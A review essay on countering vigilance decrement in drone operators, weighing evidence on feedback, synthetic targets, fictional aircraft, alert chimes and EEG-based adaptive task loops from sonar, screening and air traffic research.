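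Feedback alone can help, depending on what it covers. In *Training for vigilance*, Szalma, Hancock and colleagues (2006) found that telling people about their hits improved sensitivity, as did telling them about hits, misses and false alarms together. Telling them only about misses or only about false alarms did not. Researchers still disagree about whether feedback works by informing people or by motivating them. Diaz and Hancock set out to test this in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*.

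Software that inserts targets can give operators useful feedback by confirming when they hit one. But if an operator reports a man the software did not insert, it cannot determine whether he is armed. Operators would therefore get no correction for false alarms about real people, which synthetic targets tend to encourage. Inserting artificial unarmed people as well would allow some correction. Becker and colleagues' first experiment suggests that this need not remove the benefit of synthetic targets, since half of its block of extra displays contained no target.

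Feedback can also loosen the criterion without any synthetic targets. Kunar and colleagues asked people with no medical training to look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. The researchers falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of the cancers when most people missed 20%. These participants then missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity was no better. In another experiment, false feedback about both kinds of error increased false alarms without reducing misses. Honest encouragement may be enough, because participants also missed fewer cancers when the researchers stressed the medical importance of the search. These were single sessions, so the effect could fade over months of shifts.

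*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent targets later did better than people who had trained with rare ones, however common targets were in the test. A drone operator could therefore practice for 20 minutes before each shift by finding artificial riflemen in recorded video, without any false targets being added to the live feed. The benefit might not last long, though. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off over a few dozen images.

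### Artificial signals in sonar

*Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) provides the most relevant evidence for a military watch. Sonar operators look for weak, fleeting signals that may not come for hours, and usually get no feedback. In four experiments, artificial signals combined with feedback led to much faster detection of real targets, and the advantage generally grew as the watch went on. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefit with trained sonar operators, using prototype displays for an advanced system.

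People also spent significantly more time looking at the search display, which is direct evidence that they were more engaged. Their threshold for reporting fell, but their detection efficiency also rose, so the lower threshold does not explain the whole improvement. Mackie and colleagues showed that the higher signal rate did not explain all of it either. Feedback may account for some of the rest.

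False alarms rose modestly. Mackie and colleagues judged this tolerable because detection was so much faster and because operators quickly recognised and reported most of their mistakes. The same reasoning could apply to a drone crew that only logs what it sees, but it is less reassuring for an armed crew, because a correction helps only if it comes before somebody acts on the report.

These experiments resemble drone surveillance more closely than most laboratory searches do, because they involved long watches, rare targets and, in one case, trained military operators. The main difference is that a sonar operator looks for a trace on a display, whereas a drone operator has to interpret what people are doing. An artificial person is much harder to make convincing than an artificial trace.

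### Weapons in bags and tumours in breast scans

Airports call their version *threat image projection*. The system merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the image of a passenger's bag, and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon was artificial. It also records how many of these weapons each screener finds. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many airports, following EU rules, give more training to screeners whose score is too low. These screeners must then pass a test before they go back to work.

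Widespread use is not strong evidence that the system helps screeners find real weapons. Becker and colleagues point out that airports have mainly used it to train screeners and monitor their performance, and they treat a direct effect on detection as a possibility. Such an effect would be hard to measure at an airport because real weapons rarely turn up.

The images also may not look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images from one European airport. The screeners judged that 24% had a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe. They judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these problems. The rate was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% for weapons projected into bags.

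Screeners who learn to spot the flaws could score well without getting better at finding real weapons, so the average score of 88% at this airport does not mean that its screeners would find 88% of real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

Realism would be harder to achieve on a drone feed. An artificial man has to walk, cast a shadow in the right direction, disappear behind walls and stay in the right place as the camera moves. Screeners noticed fewer image flaws in cluttered bags than in simple ones, and an empty yard has little clutter to hide them.

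In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read every breast-screening scan and a third resolves disagreements. Chen and Howe tested whether inserted cases could replace part of this procedure. In their alternative, one person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images, all of which contained a target. The extra images raised target prevalence from 4% to 44%, which requires about 18 inserted targets for every real one. Readers knew that the extra images were coming and why, because Chen and Howe reasoned that nobody could deceive professional radiologists about this.

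Fourteen people, mostly students, served as readers in each of two experiments. In the first, they looked for a faint letter T on a noisy background. Hits probably rose (the odds were about 9 to 1), and false alarms may have risen too. The evidence for better sensitivity was weak. In the second experiment, the targets were blurred discs that resembled tumours and were easy to confuse with the background. Hits again probably rose, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

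The inserted cases may not have caused all of the extra false alarms, because the review procedure also changed. The standard procedure sent a report from only one reader to a single reviewer. Under the alternative, a suspicious spot counted as a target if either of two reviewers agreed with the reader, so a mistaken report had two chances to be confirmed.

Chen and Howe cite two studies with better results, one of professionals who examine cells for cervical cancer and one of newly trained baggage screeners. In both, bursts of frequent targets improved sensitivity as well as loosening the criterion. They suggest that inserted targets work best when people can easily tell a target from its surroundings, since a looser criterion then adds few false alarms. Telling a rifle from a shovel on a drone feed is probably closer to Chen and Howe's second experiment.

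### Fictional aircraft in automated air traffic control

Synthetic events can also be vehicles the operator has to control. In *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control*, Badea, de Rooij and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulation that resembles supervising several drones. Their 16 participants were students and staff at Delft University of Technology, most with no professional training as controllers. They supervised software that routed about 11 aircraft at a time through a sector and reported anything it did wrong.

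Eight of the participants also had about two fictional aircraft on the screen at any time, drawn in blue with a different shape. They had to steer these by hand to an exit and keep them clear of the real aircraft, because the automation did not account for them. After 67 minutes the automation failed and the fictional aircraft disappeared. Everyone then steered the real traffic by hand for 12 minutes.

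The group with fictional aircraft reported concentrating harder, but they also reported more divided attention and rated the information on the display as less helpful for understanding the situation. Some found the fictional aircraft distracting. Opinions of the idea were fairly positive. Five of the eight people in this group said that it helped them stay vigilant, and six of the eight in the other group said that it would have helped.

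The experiment could not show whether fictional aircraft help people notice failures, because all 16 participants found all seven anomalies. These were aircraft that came too close together, approached or entered restricted airspace, or left by the wrong exit. Participants knew in advance what to look for, and an anomaly came about every ten minutes on average. People in both groups said the anomalies themselves helped keep them vigilant, so drone operators who saw events that often would have little need for fictional traffic.

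Five of the eight participants who had fictional aircraft reported anomalies that were not real, compared with one of the eight who had none. Most of these reports concerned aircraft that had turned late. Badea and colleagues suggest that more engaged participants may have noticed borderline cases that the others overlooked. Participants with fictional aircraft may also have become quicker to report an anomaly, since an hour of resolving fictional conflicts could lead somebody to expect real ones. With groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance (Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p = 0.12).

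In the study by Badea and colleagues, the group with fictional aircraft clicked the mouse at about the same rate before and after the failure, while the other group clicked more afterwards. Badea and colleagues see this as an advantage because it suggested a less sudden change to manual control. However, steering fictional aircraft requires clicking, so the rate before the failure would be higher even if these participants were no better prepared. The group with fictional aircraft did not control the real traffic significantly better after the failure.

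Four participants gave the fictional aircraft low priority, and four treated them like real ones. The first group was quicker to report the one occasion when two real aircraft came too close together. With only four people in each group, this is weak evidence that the difference in priority mattered, but it would be easy to tell operators to give real traffic priority.

*Gamification for Increased Vigilance and Skill Retention*, an earlier conference paper by Badea, de Rooij and colleagues on the same experiment, stated that fictional aircraft improved supervisory performance. The 2025 article reports no significant change, and designers should rely on that version.

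Fictional vehicles also differ from synthetic targets because most of what they do is harmless. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a faster stream of harmless events makes people miss more of the important ones and steepens the vigilance decrement. Two fictional aircraft among 11 real ones may be too few for this to matter, but adding more would not necessarily help. Badea and colleagues mention the alternative of leaving some of the real aircraft under manual control. On a drone watch, the operator could plan the route of one real drone by hand while software handled the other three, with no false information on the display.

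### Choices for a drone feed

None of these experiments tested synthetic targets or vehicles on drone operators, although unpublished military tests may exist. Designers have to rely on evidence from sonar, screening and air traffic control, and should treat any benefit for drone crews as unproven.

The first decision is whether to label the synthetic events. Labels suit fictional drones and faults, which are there to give the operator something to do. They would largely defeat the purpose of an artificial rifleman, because an operator who can recognise him by a label such as a blue outline does not have to check his hands for a weapon. An unlabelled target requires the same search as a real one, but using one means sometimes deceiving the operator about what is in front of the drone.

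Despite that deception, operators can be told that the system exists. Hits probably rose in Chen and Howe's experiments even though readers knew that most of the targets would be artificial. A drone crew could likewise know roughly how often artificial targets appear, what the software records and who sees the results, and learn which targets were artificial only after responding. Badea and colleagues object that airport screeners have no choice about taking part, and suggest letting users turn such a tool on and off. That would be a reasonable condition of consent for drone crews too.

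An operator can raise their hit rate by reporting everyone who might be armed, so a minimum score like the one for airport screeners would encourage false alarms. If supervisors keep scores at all, they should also count false alarms on artificial unarmed people. False feedback like that used by Kunar and colleagues is hard to defend, because it left sensitivity unchanged and would give operators good reason to distrust the system once they found out.

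Choosing how often to insert targets involves a more awkward trade-off. Suppose 100 people appear during a four-hour watch, two of them armed. Making 20% of the people on screen appear armed would take about 22 artificial riflemen, or one every 11 minutes. If each took 15 seconds to deal with, they would add only about 2 percentage points to utilisation, so any benefit would have to come mostly from operators expecting more armed people and watching more closely. But more than 90% of the riflemen on screen would be artificial. An operator who noticed this might respond to a real one slowly, or without much concern. Badea and colleagues warn that repeated fictional threats can desensitise people.

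The problem gets worse as real targets become rarer. If only one person in 1,000 were armed, raising that share to 20% would take about 250 artificial riflemen for each real one. A lower rate, perhaps two or three artificial targets an hour at irregular times, would be easier to justify, but nobody has established what rate would be enough on such a slow watch. Spreading the artificial targets out seems sensible, because the effect of a burst fades and a long burst would distract the operator from the real scene.

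The software should reveal an artificial target as soon as the operator responds to it, before the report goes to anybody else. If the operator misses the target, the software can notify them once the target has left the scene. But an operator who reports a man and sees no message may take this as confirmation that the threat is real, when it shows only that the software did not draw the man. In the example of 1,000 people, 69% of reports about real people were correct when the observer expected a prevalence of 2%, but only 22% were when the observer expected 20%.

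Synthetic events must also disappear quickly in an emergency. In Badea and colleagues' simulation, the fictional aircraft vanished when the automation failed, but the researchers had scripted the failure and knew when it would happen. Real software may not detect a problem. The operator therefore needs a single control that removes everything artificial, and the system should do the same automatically after any serious alarm or loss of the video link. The display should then show a clear message that only real objects remain.

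The expectations created by artificial targets persist for a while after the targets are removed. In laboratory searches, the effect takes a few dozen judgments to wear off. If the same is true for drone operators, one who sees 25 people an hour might remain too ready to report a weapon for an hour or more. Switching off the artificial targets when a mission becomes dangerous could therefore be too late.

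### When a report could lead to a strike

The most obvious danger on an armed drone is that someone mistakes an artificial rifleman for a real one and fires at the place where he appeared. Engineers can reduce this risk by drawing synthetic targets only on the operator's own display and keeping them out of recordings and any video that commanders, analysts or ground troops see. The software could also block weapon release and laser targeting while anything artificial is visible. This block might delay a legitimate action, which is another reason to let operators clear synthetic targets from the display instantly.

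These precautions do not protect a real man carrying a shovel. If artificial riflemen have made the operator readier to see weapons, the operator may sincerely report the shovel as a rifle, and the software will have nothing to retract because the man is real. A second person could check the original video before anyone acts, but they would need to have not been watching the artificial targets to avoid the same expectations. An operator who has learned that almost every rifleman is artificial may also make the opposite mistake and hesitate over a real one who is about to attack friendly troops.

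Disguised targets therefore should not appear on the live feed of a crew that may have to use weapons. An armed crew could instead practise on recorded video before the shift, with feedback on false alarms as well as misses. The video should not show so many armed figures that the crew starts the watch expecting them everywhere. Disguised targets are easier to defend on an unarmed search for a missing hiker, where a miss may be fatal and a false alarm may waste only a few minutes.

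## Variable-rate alerts

An alert prompts the operator to look at the display but gives him nothing to do there. He has to answer a quiz question or report an artificial rifleman, but a chime ends in a few seconds and adds nothing to the yard he is watching. Alerts are therefore easy to add and unlikely to overload anyone, but they don't help an operator who is already watching.

Cummings's group at MIT tested chimes that came more often at some points in a mission than at others. They took the idea from one participant in Hart's study.

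### The runner-up who kept looking back

This man came second out of 30, although he spent about two hours of the mission in a heated political debate with a woman in his group. He sat with his back to the screen but turned round to check on his vehicles about 42 times an hour, and Hart credited his score to this cyclical switching of attention. The woman also looked away whenever he did, but at a project on her laptop, and she did not do nearly as well.

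Accounts differ on how much of the time he was distracted. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) give about 45% in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Hart's thesis gives 37% for distraction and 45% for full attention to the mission, so the later paper probably swapped the two figures. Cummings and colleagues give "almost one-third". He spent much of the time away from the display by any of these figures.

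The runner-up's results are weak evidence for a design because he is only one person, and Hart singled him out after seeing the scores. Distraction generally went with worse results. The participants who did best at destroying targets were distracted 41% of the time, and those who did worst 56%. Two others among the top eight were distracted for about 70% of the session, which suggests that a good score in this simulation did not always require much watching. The runner-up also chose when to look. He may have turned round when the argument paused, or when he expected a vehicle to need him. Scheduled chimes can prompt operators to look at similar intervals, but they can't reproduce his judgement about when to look.

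### Nine students and a doorbell

Mkrtchyan and colleagues had nine MIT students supervise four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions on different days, one with alerts and one without. The order varied between students. Each mission contained six targets, three of them hostile. The students worked in groups of three and could talk, read, eat and use their laptops.

Each alert was four doorbell-like chimes, played over wireless headphones and lasting about three seconds in total. The number of alerts rose and fell sinusoidally, which was meant to make operators turn toward the mission and away from it in cycles. Two researchers then watched all 18 videos and judged whether each student was giving the display full, partial or no attention.

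Alerts made no significant difference to scores, attention or utilisation, though average scores were lower with them. Some students said the alerts confused them because they could not see why the system was prompting them when they had been working for some time.

This null result is weak evidence that the alerts have no effect. With nine people, a paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference about as large as the standard deviation of the individual differences, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The students were also rarely distracted, so the alerts had little room to help. They gave the display full attention 64% of the time and none 12% of the time (about 29 minutes per session), compared with 34% and 44% in Hart's study. Their average score on a boredom-proneness questionnaire was 7.8, below the US average of about 10.5. In a thesis on the same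 experiment, *Modeling operator performance in low task load supervisory domains* (2011), Mkrtchyan calls the students exceptional performers and concludes that alerts are not useful for people who can already sustain attention.

Professional operators may be less attentive than these students because they would know the system better. Full attention fell to 58% in the second session, and several students said they now knew the system well enough to watch it less closely.

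### Work that operators make for themselves

The mission's required tasks took up only 2.1% of the students' time, about five minutes in four hours, but the students were busy for 14.6%, or 35 minutes. They spent the other half hour on work the mission didn't require, such as changing the areas their vehicles were searching.

Hart had also seen participants make extra work for themselves, and those who did so more tended to be less distracted (a correlation of −0.41). The participant who came first in that study had to work for 1.6% of the session but worked for 15%. She and the woman who came third were the only participants who said they felt busy.

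If creating extra work for themselves keeps operators attentive, alerts could help by prompting them to do it. The 2012 experiment showed no sign of this, since utilisation was about the same with and without alerts. How much extra work operators can create also depends on the system. An operator with four vehicles and a map can always redraw a search area, but one watching a single house through a fixed camera has far fewer options, so utilisation on a real watch could stay closer to what the mission requires.

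### The one participant who seemed to benefit

Mkrtchyan and colleagues nevertheless suggest that alerts can help operators who are easily distracted, based on one man who was the least attentive of the nine participants in the session with alerts. In that session he gave the display full attention 40% of the time, partial attention 29% and none 31%. He was also the only participant whose attention rose and fell significantly with the number of alerts. His score was above the group's average with alerts and below it without them.

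The correlation could easily be chance. If alerts had no effect, nine independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result 37% of the time, and at least one in the hoped-for direction about 20% of the time. The true chances are probably higher, because attention drifts slowly and two slowly changing measures often correlate by chance. The claim is more plausible because the correlation appeared in the most distracted student, who had the most room to respond. But even a real correlation would mean only that he attended more when chimes were frequent and less when they were rare. His total attention could have stayed the same, and he could have missed a man leaving the house during the part of each cycle when chimes were rare.

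The performance scores are even weaker evidence, because this student scored lower with alerts than without them. He looks like a success only in comparison with the others, whose average was also lower with alerts. Suppose, using invented scores out of two, that he got 1.5 with alerts and 1.6 without, while the group averaged 1.4 with alerts and 1.7 without. He would be above average with alerts and below average without them, as Mkrtchyan and colleagues describe, but only because his score dropped less than the group's average did.

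The session with alerts was also his first. Practice might have raised his second score and hidden a real benefit of the alerts, although scores across the group did not differ significantly between first and second sessions. The order could also have made the alerts look more helpful than they were, since the students were more attentive in their first session. Two sessions from one person are not enough to distinguish these possibilities. The experiment suggested, but did not test, the reasonable idea that alerts help distractible operators.

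### Signals with and without information

The chimes were *content-free cues*, which carry no information about the mission. If the mindlessness account is right, such cues should help. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, tested this on 498 people doing a visual monitoring task. Some received the cues, some switched briefly to another task, and the rest did neither.

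Sensitivity fell and responses slowed by about the same amount in every group. The groups also reported similar workload and amounts of thinking unrelated to the task. The study had enough participants for Helton and Russell's Bayesian analysis to give substantial support to there being no difference between the groups.

Signals felt on the skin have done no better. *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators* (Aghaei, Burns and Morita, 2011) tested a vibrating belt for the Canadian military. For 40 minutes, 98 participants watched bars or listened to bursts of noise that came 40 times a minute, and tried to detect the one in 40 that was shorter than usual. In the last ten minutes, the belt vibrated about 12 or 28 times a minute for some participants, who were told to ignore it.

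Performance kept falling in the groups with vibrations, and neither rate produced a significant benefit. A five-minute rest significantly improved detection among people who were listening, but not among those who were watching. These were interim results with only 11 to 14 people in each group, so the belt may still have a modest benefit. The vibrations may also have been a weaker prompt because people were told to ignore them.

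In both experiments, a fast task kept people at the display, so a cue could help only by restoring the attention of someone who was already there. A drone operator may have turned away to a laptop or a colleague, and a chime could turn him back. The laboratory results therefore do not rule out alerts for operators who look away, but they suggest that a chime will not help an operator who is looking at the display while thinking about something else. The video coding in the 2012 experiment could not have detected this kind of inattention, because it counted somebody gazing blankly at the screen as attentive.

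Cues seem more promising when they give the operator information. Even the ring tone that reduced misses in St. John and Risser's experiment sounded only after a missed target. Wang and colleagues gave participants a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was coming from. Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone, with no increase in workload. Their ratings improved even when the screens were off and they had only the vest, so they may have been rating how easy the hazards were to locate rather than how much they knew about the scene. The trials were also short, and hazards appeared soon after each one began, so the experiment is a poor test of boredom.

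Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, used an eye tracker to avoid prompting people who were already looking at the right place. Twenty-five participants, mostly officer cadets, commanded a simulated convoy protected by three drones. If a commander had not noticed an important change within three seconds, such as the loss of a drone, the display showed a message or a flashing box. Decisions improved significantly, and 88% of participants did not notice the cues as such, unlike the students, who were puzzled by the chimes. But these commanders were busy, and the software could already identify what they had missed. On a quiet watch, it is harder to alert operators to something the software has not recognised, such as a man at a door.

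### How alerts fail

Averages over a whole session can hide how alerts go wrong, so a designer needs to look at what happens just after each one.

| Failure | What it would look like in the data |
|---|---|
| Habituation | Operators turn to the display after an alert less and less often, and this falls faster than their attention at other times |
| Annoyance | Frustration ratings rise, and operators mute the alerts, turn them down or take off their headphones |
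| Confusion with real alarms | Operators respond more slowly to real alarms, or give needless commands just after an alert |
| Interruption | Operators who were already working miss more targets, or finish tasks more slowly, in the seconds after an alert |

Aghaei and colleagues expected habituation to make the more frequent vibrations less effective, but they found no significant difference between the two rates. Ten minutes of vibrations is also too short a test to reveal much about their effect over months of shifts. Participants rated annoyance at only 1.2 out of 5 for the lower rate and 1.5 for the higher, but some could hardly feel the belt. The researchers suggest trying stronger vibrations, which might rouse people better but would probably annoy them more.

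The students' confusion in the 2012 experiment suggests that operators could confuse alerts with real alarms. An operator who cannot tell why a chime sounded may look for a fault that does not exist and interfere with the automation, although the unchanged utilisation suggests that this did not happen often in the experiment. A more dangerous mistake would be to treat a low-battery warning as another meaningless chime after hearing dozens of them. The alert should therefore sound unlike any alarm, and the crew should know what it means. A vibrating alert would be easier to distinguish from an audible alarm, although Jei and colleagues cite studies in which people misread where a vibration was or what it meant.

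Interruption could also explain why alerts appear to have no effect. If a chime brings back a distracted operator but breaks a focused one's concentration, the two effects may cancel out in the average. To separate them, a designer can have the software schedule alerts and silently skip half of them at random. Comparing the minute after a chime with the minute after a skipped one, separately for operators who were and were not watching, would show which operators the alerts help. Six scheduled alerts an hour would give 24 moments to compare in a four-hour session, instead of a single average.

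### The missing follow-up

Mkrtchyan and colleagues called for another long, quiet experiment with people who have trouble sustaining attention. They also wanted to know whether alerts should depend on what the operator is doing or what is happening in the mission, instead of following a preset pattern. No trial of alerts on easily distracted drone operators appears to have followed. In 2016, *Boredom in the Workplace*, a review of boredom research, still called for targeted ways to reduce boredom. Gao left the design of such measures to further research.

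Researchers could choose participants for that trial by filming everyone in a first session without alerts and keeping those who were often distracted. This would be better than using a boredom questionnaire, which may not pick out the right people, since the best and worst performers in 2012 had the same level of boredom proneness. Some of those chosen would be less distracted the next time even without alerts, so researchers should assign them at random to alerts or no alerts. A further group should hear the same number of alerts at a steady rate, because the 2012 experiment compared a varying rate only with no alerts.

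## When to add load and when to take it away

A spoken question may help an operator whose mind has wandered, but it can also distract one who is about to notice a man at a door. Designers therefore have to decide when an added task should start and stop, as well as what it should be. The software can base the timing on the clock, the mission or an estimate of the operator's state. A few experiments suggest that using the operator's state can improve timing, but there is better evidence that such systems relieve busy people than that they engage bored ones.

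### Clock, mission or operator

A fixed or random schedule needs no sensors and avoids errors in measuring the operator's attention. Mishler and Chen's randomly timed questions reduced misses, but French and colleagues, and later Carretta and French, found no benefit from scheduled interruptions.

A schedule can also add load when attention usually fades. Atchley and colleagues gave drivers a verbal task only at the end of a 90-minute drive, and their steering improved, but drivers in every group reported less engagement after the drive than before it. Such a schedule depends on knowing roughly when fatigue will set in, which varies with the person and how well they slept.

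Under a mission-based rule, the software might ask questions only while every drone is cruising and at least ten minutes from its next planned task. Such a rule can also replace measuring the operator directly. Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues (2005), in *Enabling Improved Performance though a Closed-Loop Adaptive System*, describe an aircraft system that used the projected time until impact to infer that the pilot was incapacitated, then pulled up automatically. On a drone watch, mission events are a better guide to removing load than to adding it. An approaching waypoint means work is coming, but an hour without events does not show whether the operator is still watching.

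The third kind of rule is a *closed loop*, in which software estimates the operator's attention or workload and changes the task in response, which then affects the next estimate. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) cites an air traffic control study that compared three triggers: EEG (electrical recordings from the scalp), traffic complexity, and both together. Participants found the task less complex and thought they performed better when the software used EEG alone. This mildly supports measuring the operator and suggests that adding indicators does not always help.

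### A simple closed loop

Suppose that software can play a short spoken question every two minutes, and that it scores the operator's engagement from 0 to 100. With invented thresholds, the loop could work like this:

1. Every minute, calculate the average engagement score for the past minute.
2. If the questions are off and the score is below 40, turn them on.
3. If the questions are on and the score is above 60, turn them off.
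4. If the score is between 40 and 60, change nothing.
5. After any change, wait at least four minutes before making another.
6. If a real event begins, stop the questions at once, regardless of the score or the waiting time. Keep them off until ten minutes after the event ends.

| Minute | Score | Questions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | Off | Between the thresholds |
| 1 | 38 | Turned on | Below 40 |
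| 2 | 52 | On | Between the thresholds |
| 3 | 63 | On | Above 60, but only two minutes since the last change |
| 4 | 48 | On | Between the thresholds |
| 5 | 56 | On | Between the thresholds |
| 6 | 64 | Turned off | Above 60, and five minutes since the last change |
| 7 | 39 | Off | Below 40, but only one minute since the last change |
| 8 | 51 | Off | Between the thresholds |
| 9 | 47 | Off | Between the thresholds |
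| 10 | 36 | Turned on | Below 40, and four minutes since the last change |
| 11 | 45 | Turned off 20 seconds later | A drone reports an engine fault |

The loop switched the questions on or off three times in the first ten minutes. With a single threshold at 50 and no waiting time, it would have switched them seven times. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) explains that when software keeps passing tasks back and forth, people have to keep working out what state each task is in, which can itself raise their workload. But software that reviews its decision only every five minutes could leave somebody overloaded for that long.

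Thresholds for adding or removing load have to come from tests on the specific task. Hussein and Abbass cite research on the workload level at which automation should activate. Raising that threshold improved situation awareness in some cases while also increasing workload, but in others it only increased workload.

The loop would be safer with a time limit and a way for the operator to stop the questions. The software may not recognise every real event, so one key should stop the questions, and sending any report should stop them too. If the score is still low after 15 minutes of questions, the operator may be short of sleep, and the software should suggest a relief operator rather than ask more.

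Even a well-tuned loop reacts slowly. Heard and colleagues' system estimated workload every five seconds from the previous 30 seconds of data, and its workload rule required three estimates in a row before changing anything, so it could take about 10 to 45 seconds to respond to a sudden change. The suspicious behaviour in French and colleagues' videos was typically visible for 11 seconds. A loop like this is better suited to inattention lasting minutes than to brief lapses.

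### Does measuring attention improve the timing?

In a 2009 study, St. John and Risser gave 18 participants a 40-minute vigilance task. A mentally demanding secondary task began either when eye, head and EEG measures indicated inattention or at random times. In both conditions, participants missed more targets as the session went on, but Kobus and colleagues report that they missed 17% fewer overall when the secondary task followed detected inattention than when it began at random.

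This is the most direct evidence that a closed loop can time a secondary task better than chance. However, the study compared two ways of adding the task, so it does not show that either was better than adding no task. Badly timed tasks could have made the random condition worse than an ordinary watch without them.

The sensors were only moderately good at predicting misses. In an earlier year of the project, Kobus and colleagues had combined four measures: how wide the eyes were open, how much the head nodded and two EEG scores. Together these accounted for 42% of the variation in miss rates between five-minute blocks, and no single measure accounted for more than 13%.

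When the researchers analysed each participant separately, the share of variation explained ranged from 32% to 91%. These percentages are inflated because each person contributed only ten blocks, and four columns of random numbers would explain 44% of the variation in ten blocks on average. Predicting which five-minute block will be bad is also easier than detecting the moment when someone stops watching.

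In *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters*, a report for NASA, Freeman (2000) tested a feedback loop that changed the event rate of the main task. For 40 minutes, students watched pairs of lines flash on a screen and looked for an occasional taller pair. The software calculated an engagement index from the EEG, dividing fast beta activity by the sum of slower alpha and theta activity, and compared it with each student's baseline. When the index fell more than 0.4 standard deviations below the baseline, the software raised the rate from 20 flashes a minute to 60. When the index rose more than 0.4 above, the software lowered the rate to six. A second group had the opposite rule, so a drop in engagement slowed the task.

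Each student in these two groups also had a matched partner, who saw the same sequence of rates but whose own EEG did not affect it. Students whose task sped up when their attention dropped detected a larger share of targets at the end than at the start. In the group with the opposite rule, the share fell below half. But the first group's partners also improved after an early dip and ended up performing about as well as that group. The changing rate may therefore have helped whether or not it matched the student's attention. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from tying the rate to attention.

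*Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) used the same kind of comparison with 36 participants and found that timing did matter. In one group, software switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control according to each person's EEG. These participants tracked more accurately and reported less workload than partners who received the same switches, and than a group who received them in random order.

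The results may differ because tracking requires continuous steering, while Freeman's students mostly watched, as a drone operator does over a quiet house. A designer cannot assume that a loop that improves steering will also help an operator keep watch.

Freeman also had two groups watch at constant rates. Students who saw 60 flashes a minute had a higher engagement index than those who saw six, but they detected a smaller share of the targets. The loop therefore shouldn't aim only to keep the index high, because that would favor the faster rate despite worse detection.

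### Giving underloaded people a task

SAHRTA is one of the few systems designed both to relieve overloaded people and to give underloaded people more to do. Heard and colleagues tested it in a simulation of a remotely piloted aircraft. Participants used a joystick to keep a marker centred, corrected lights and gauges, balanced fuel tanks and answered radio calls. Each task was at a separate screen, so participants had to walk between them.

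In the underload condition, automation did the tracking, one light or gauge needed attention each minute and no more than two radio calls came in. In the overload condition, participants tracked by hand, with 20 lights or gauges and at least eight calls a minute. The normal condition was in between. All participants went through seven blocks of seven and a half minutes, which covered the changes between these levels.

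SAHRTA estimated workload from the same kinds of measures Adams and colleagues used with their swarm commanders, and it predicted performance a minute ahead on a scale from 0 to 1. When it estimated overload three times in a row, or predicted performance fell below 0.70, it automated the tasks the participant was not working on. When it estimated underload three times in a row, or predicted performance rose above 0.85, it returned all tasks to the participant. In practice, it gave underloaded participants the tracking task.

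These rules can conflict. If a bored operator's predicted performance fell below 0.70, one rule would take work away while another would give it back. A designer who wants to engage bored operators would need to give the underload rule priority.

SAHRTA was better at removing load than at adding it. Ten of the 18 participants worked without the system, and eight worked with it. In the underload blocks, extra tracking barely changed estimated workload, which averaged 9.8 without the system and 10.6 with it on a scale from 0 to 62. Participants' own ratings did not differ significantly. In the overload blocks, estimated workload was 44.0 without the system and 39.8 with it, and participants who used the system rated their workload significantly lower.

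Performance in the underload blocks did improve on some tasks. SAHRTA could change who did a task, how it communicated with people (for example, through a sound instead of a visual signal), or both:

| Underload blocks | No SAHRTA | Task changes only | Communication changes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could return tracking to the participant | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lights and gauges corrected in time | 69% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
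| Average response time | 4.3 s | 2.9 s | 5.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Time with fuel in range | 79% | 91% | 92% | 84% |

Most of the improvement in correcting lights and gauges also appeared in the group that had no extra tracking, so added load cannot explain all of it. Faster responses are the best sign that tracking itself might have helped. But only four people had task changes alone, and at one light or gauge a minute they would have corrected about 30 in total. Heard and colleagues' overall performance score cannot show whether tracking helped, because it included tracking only for the people who had to do it.

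Heard and colleagues attribute the weak effect on workload partly to their choice of task. The software could not give people more radio calls or faulty gauges, since these represented real events in the simulation. Similarly, a drone system can give operators made-up tasks or work that automation was doing, but it cannot cause real events, such as somebody leaving the house. The study also had only two underload blocks, each seven and a half minutes long. The first came straight after an overload block, when participants may have welcomed a rest. A longer watch would better test whether tracking relieves boredom.

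### Adding information instead of tasks

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raised load by giving pilots more information. Pilots went through a helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality while wearing an fNIRS headband, which measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Software classified working memory, attention and perception separately as underloaded, optimal or overloaded, and a language model then chose what guidance to give. Underloaded pilots received more detail through images, speech and text, while overloaded pilots received mainly visual cues for the essential steps.

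Eight licensed pilots tried this adaptive system, randomly chosen guidance, and a version with only the checklist and error correction. The adaptive system kept working memory in the optimal range more often than either alternative, but it made no difference to attention. Random guidance was better at keeping perception in the optimal range.

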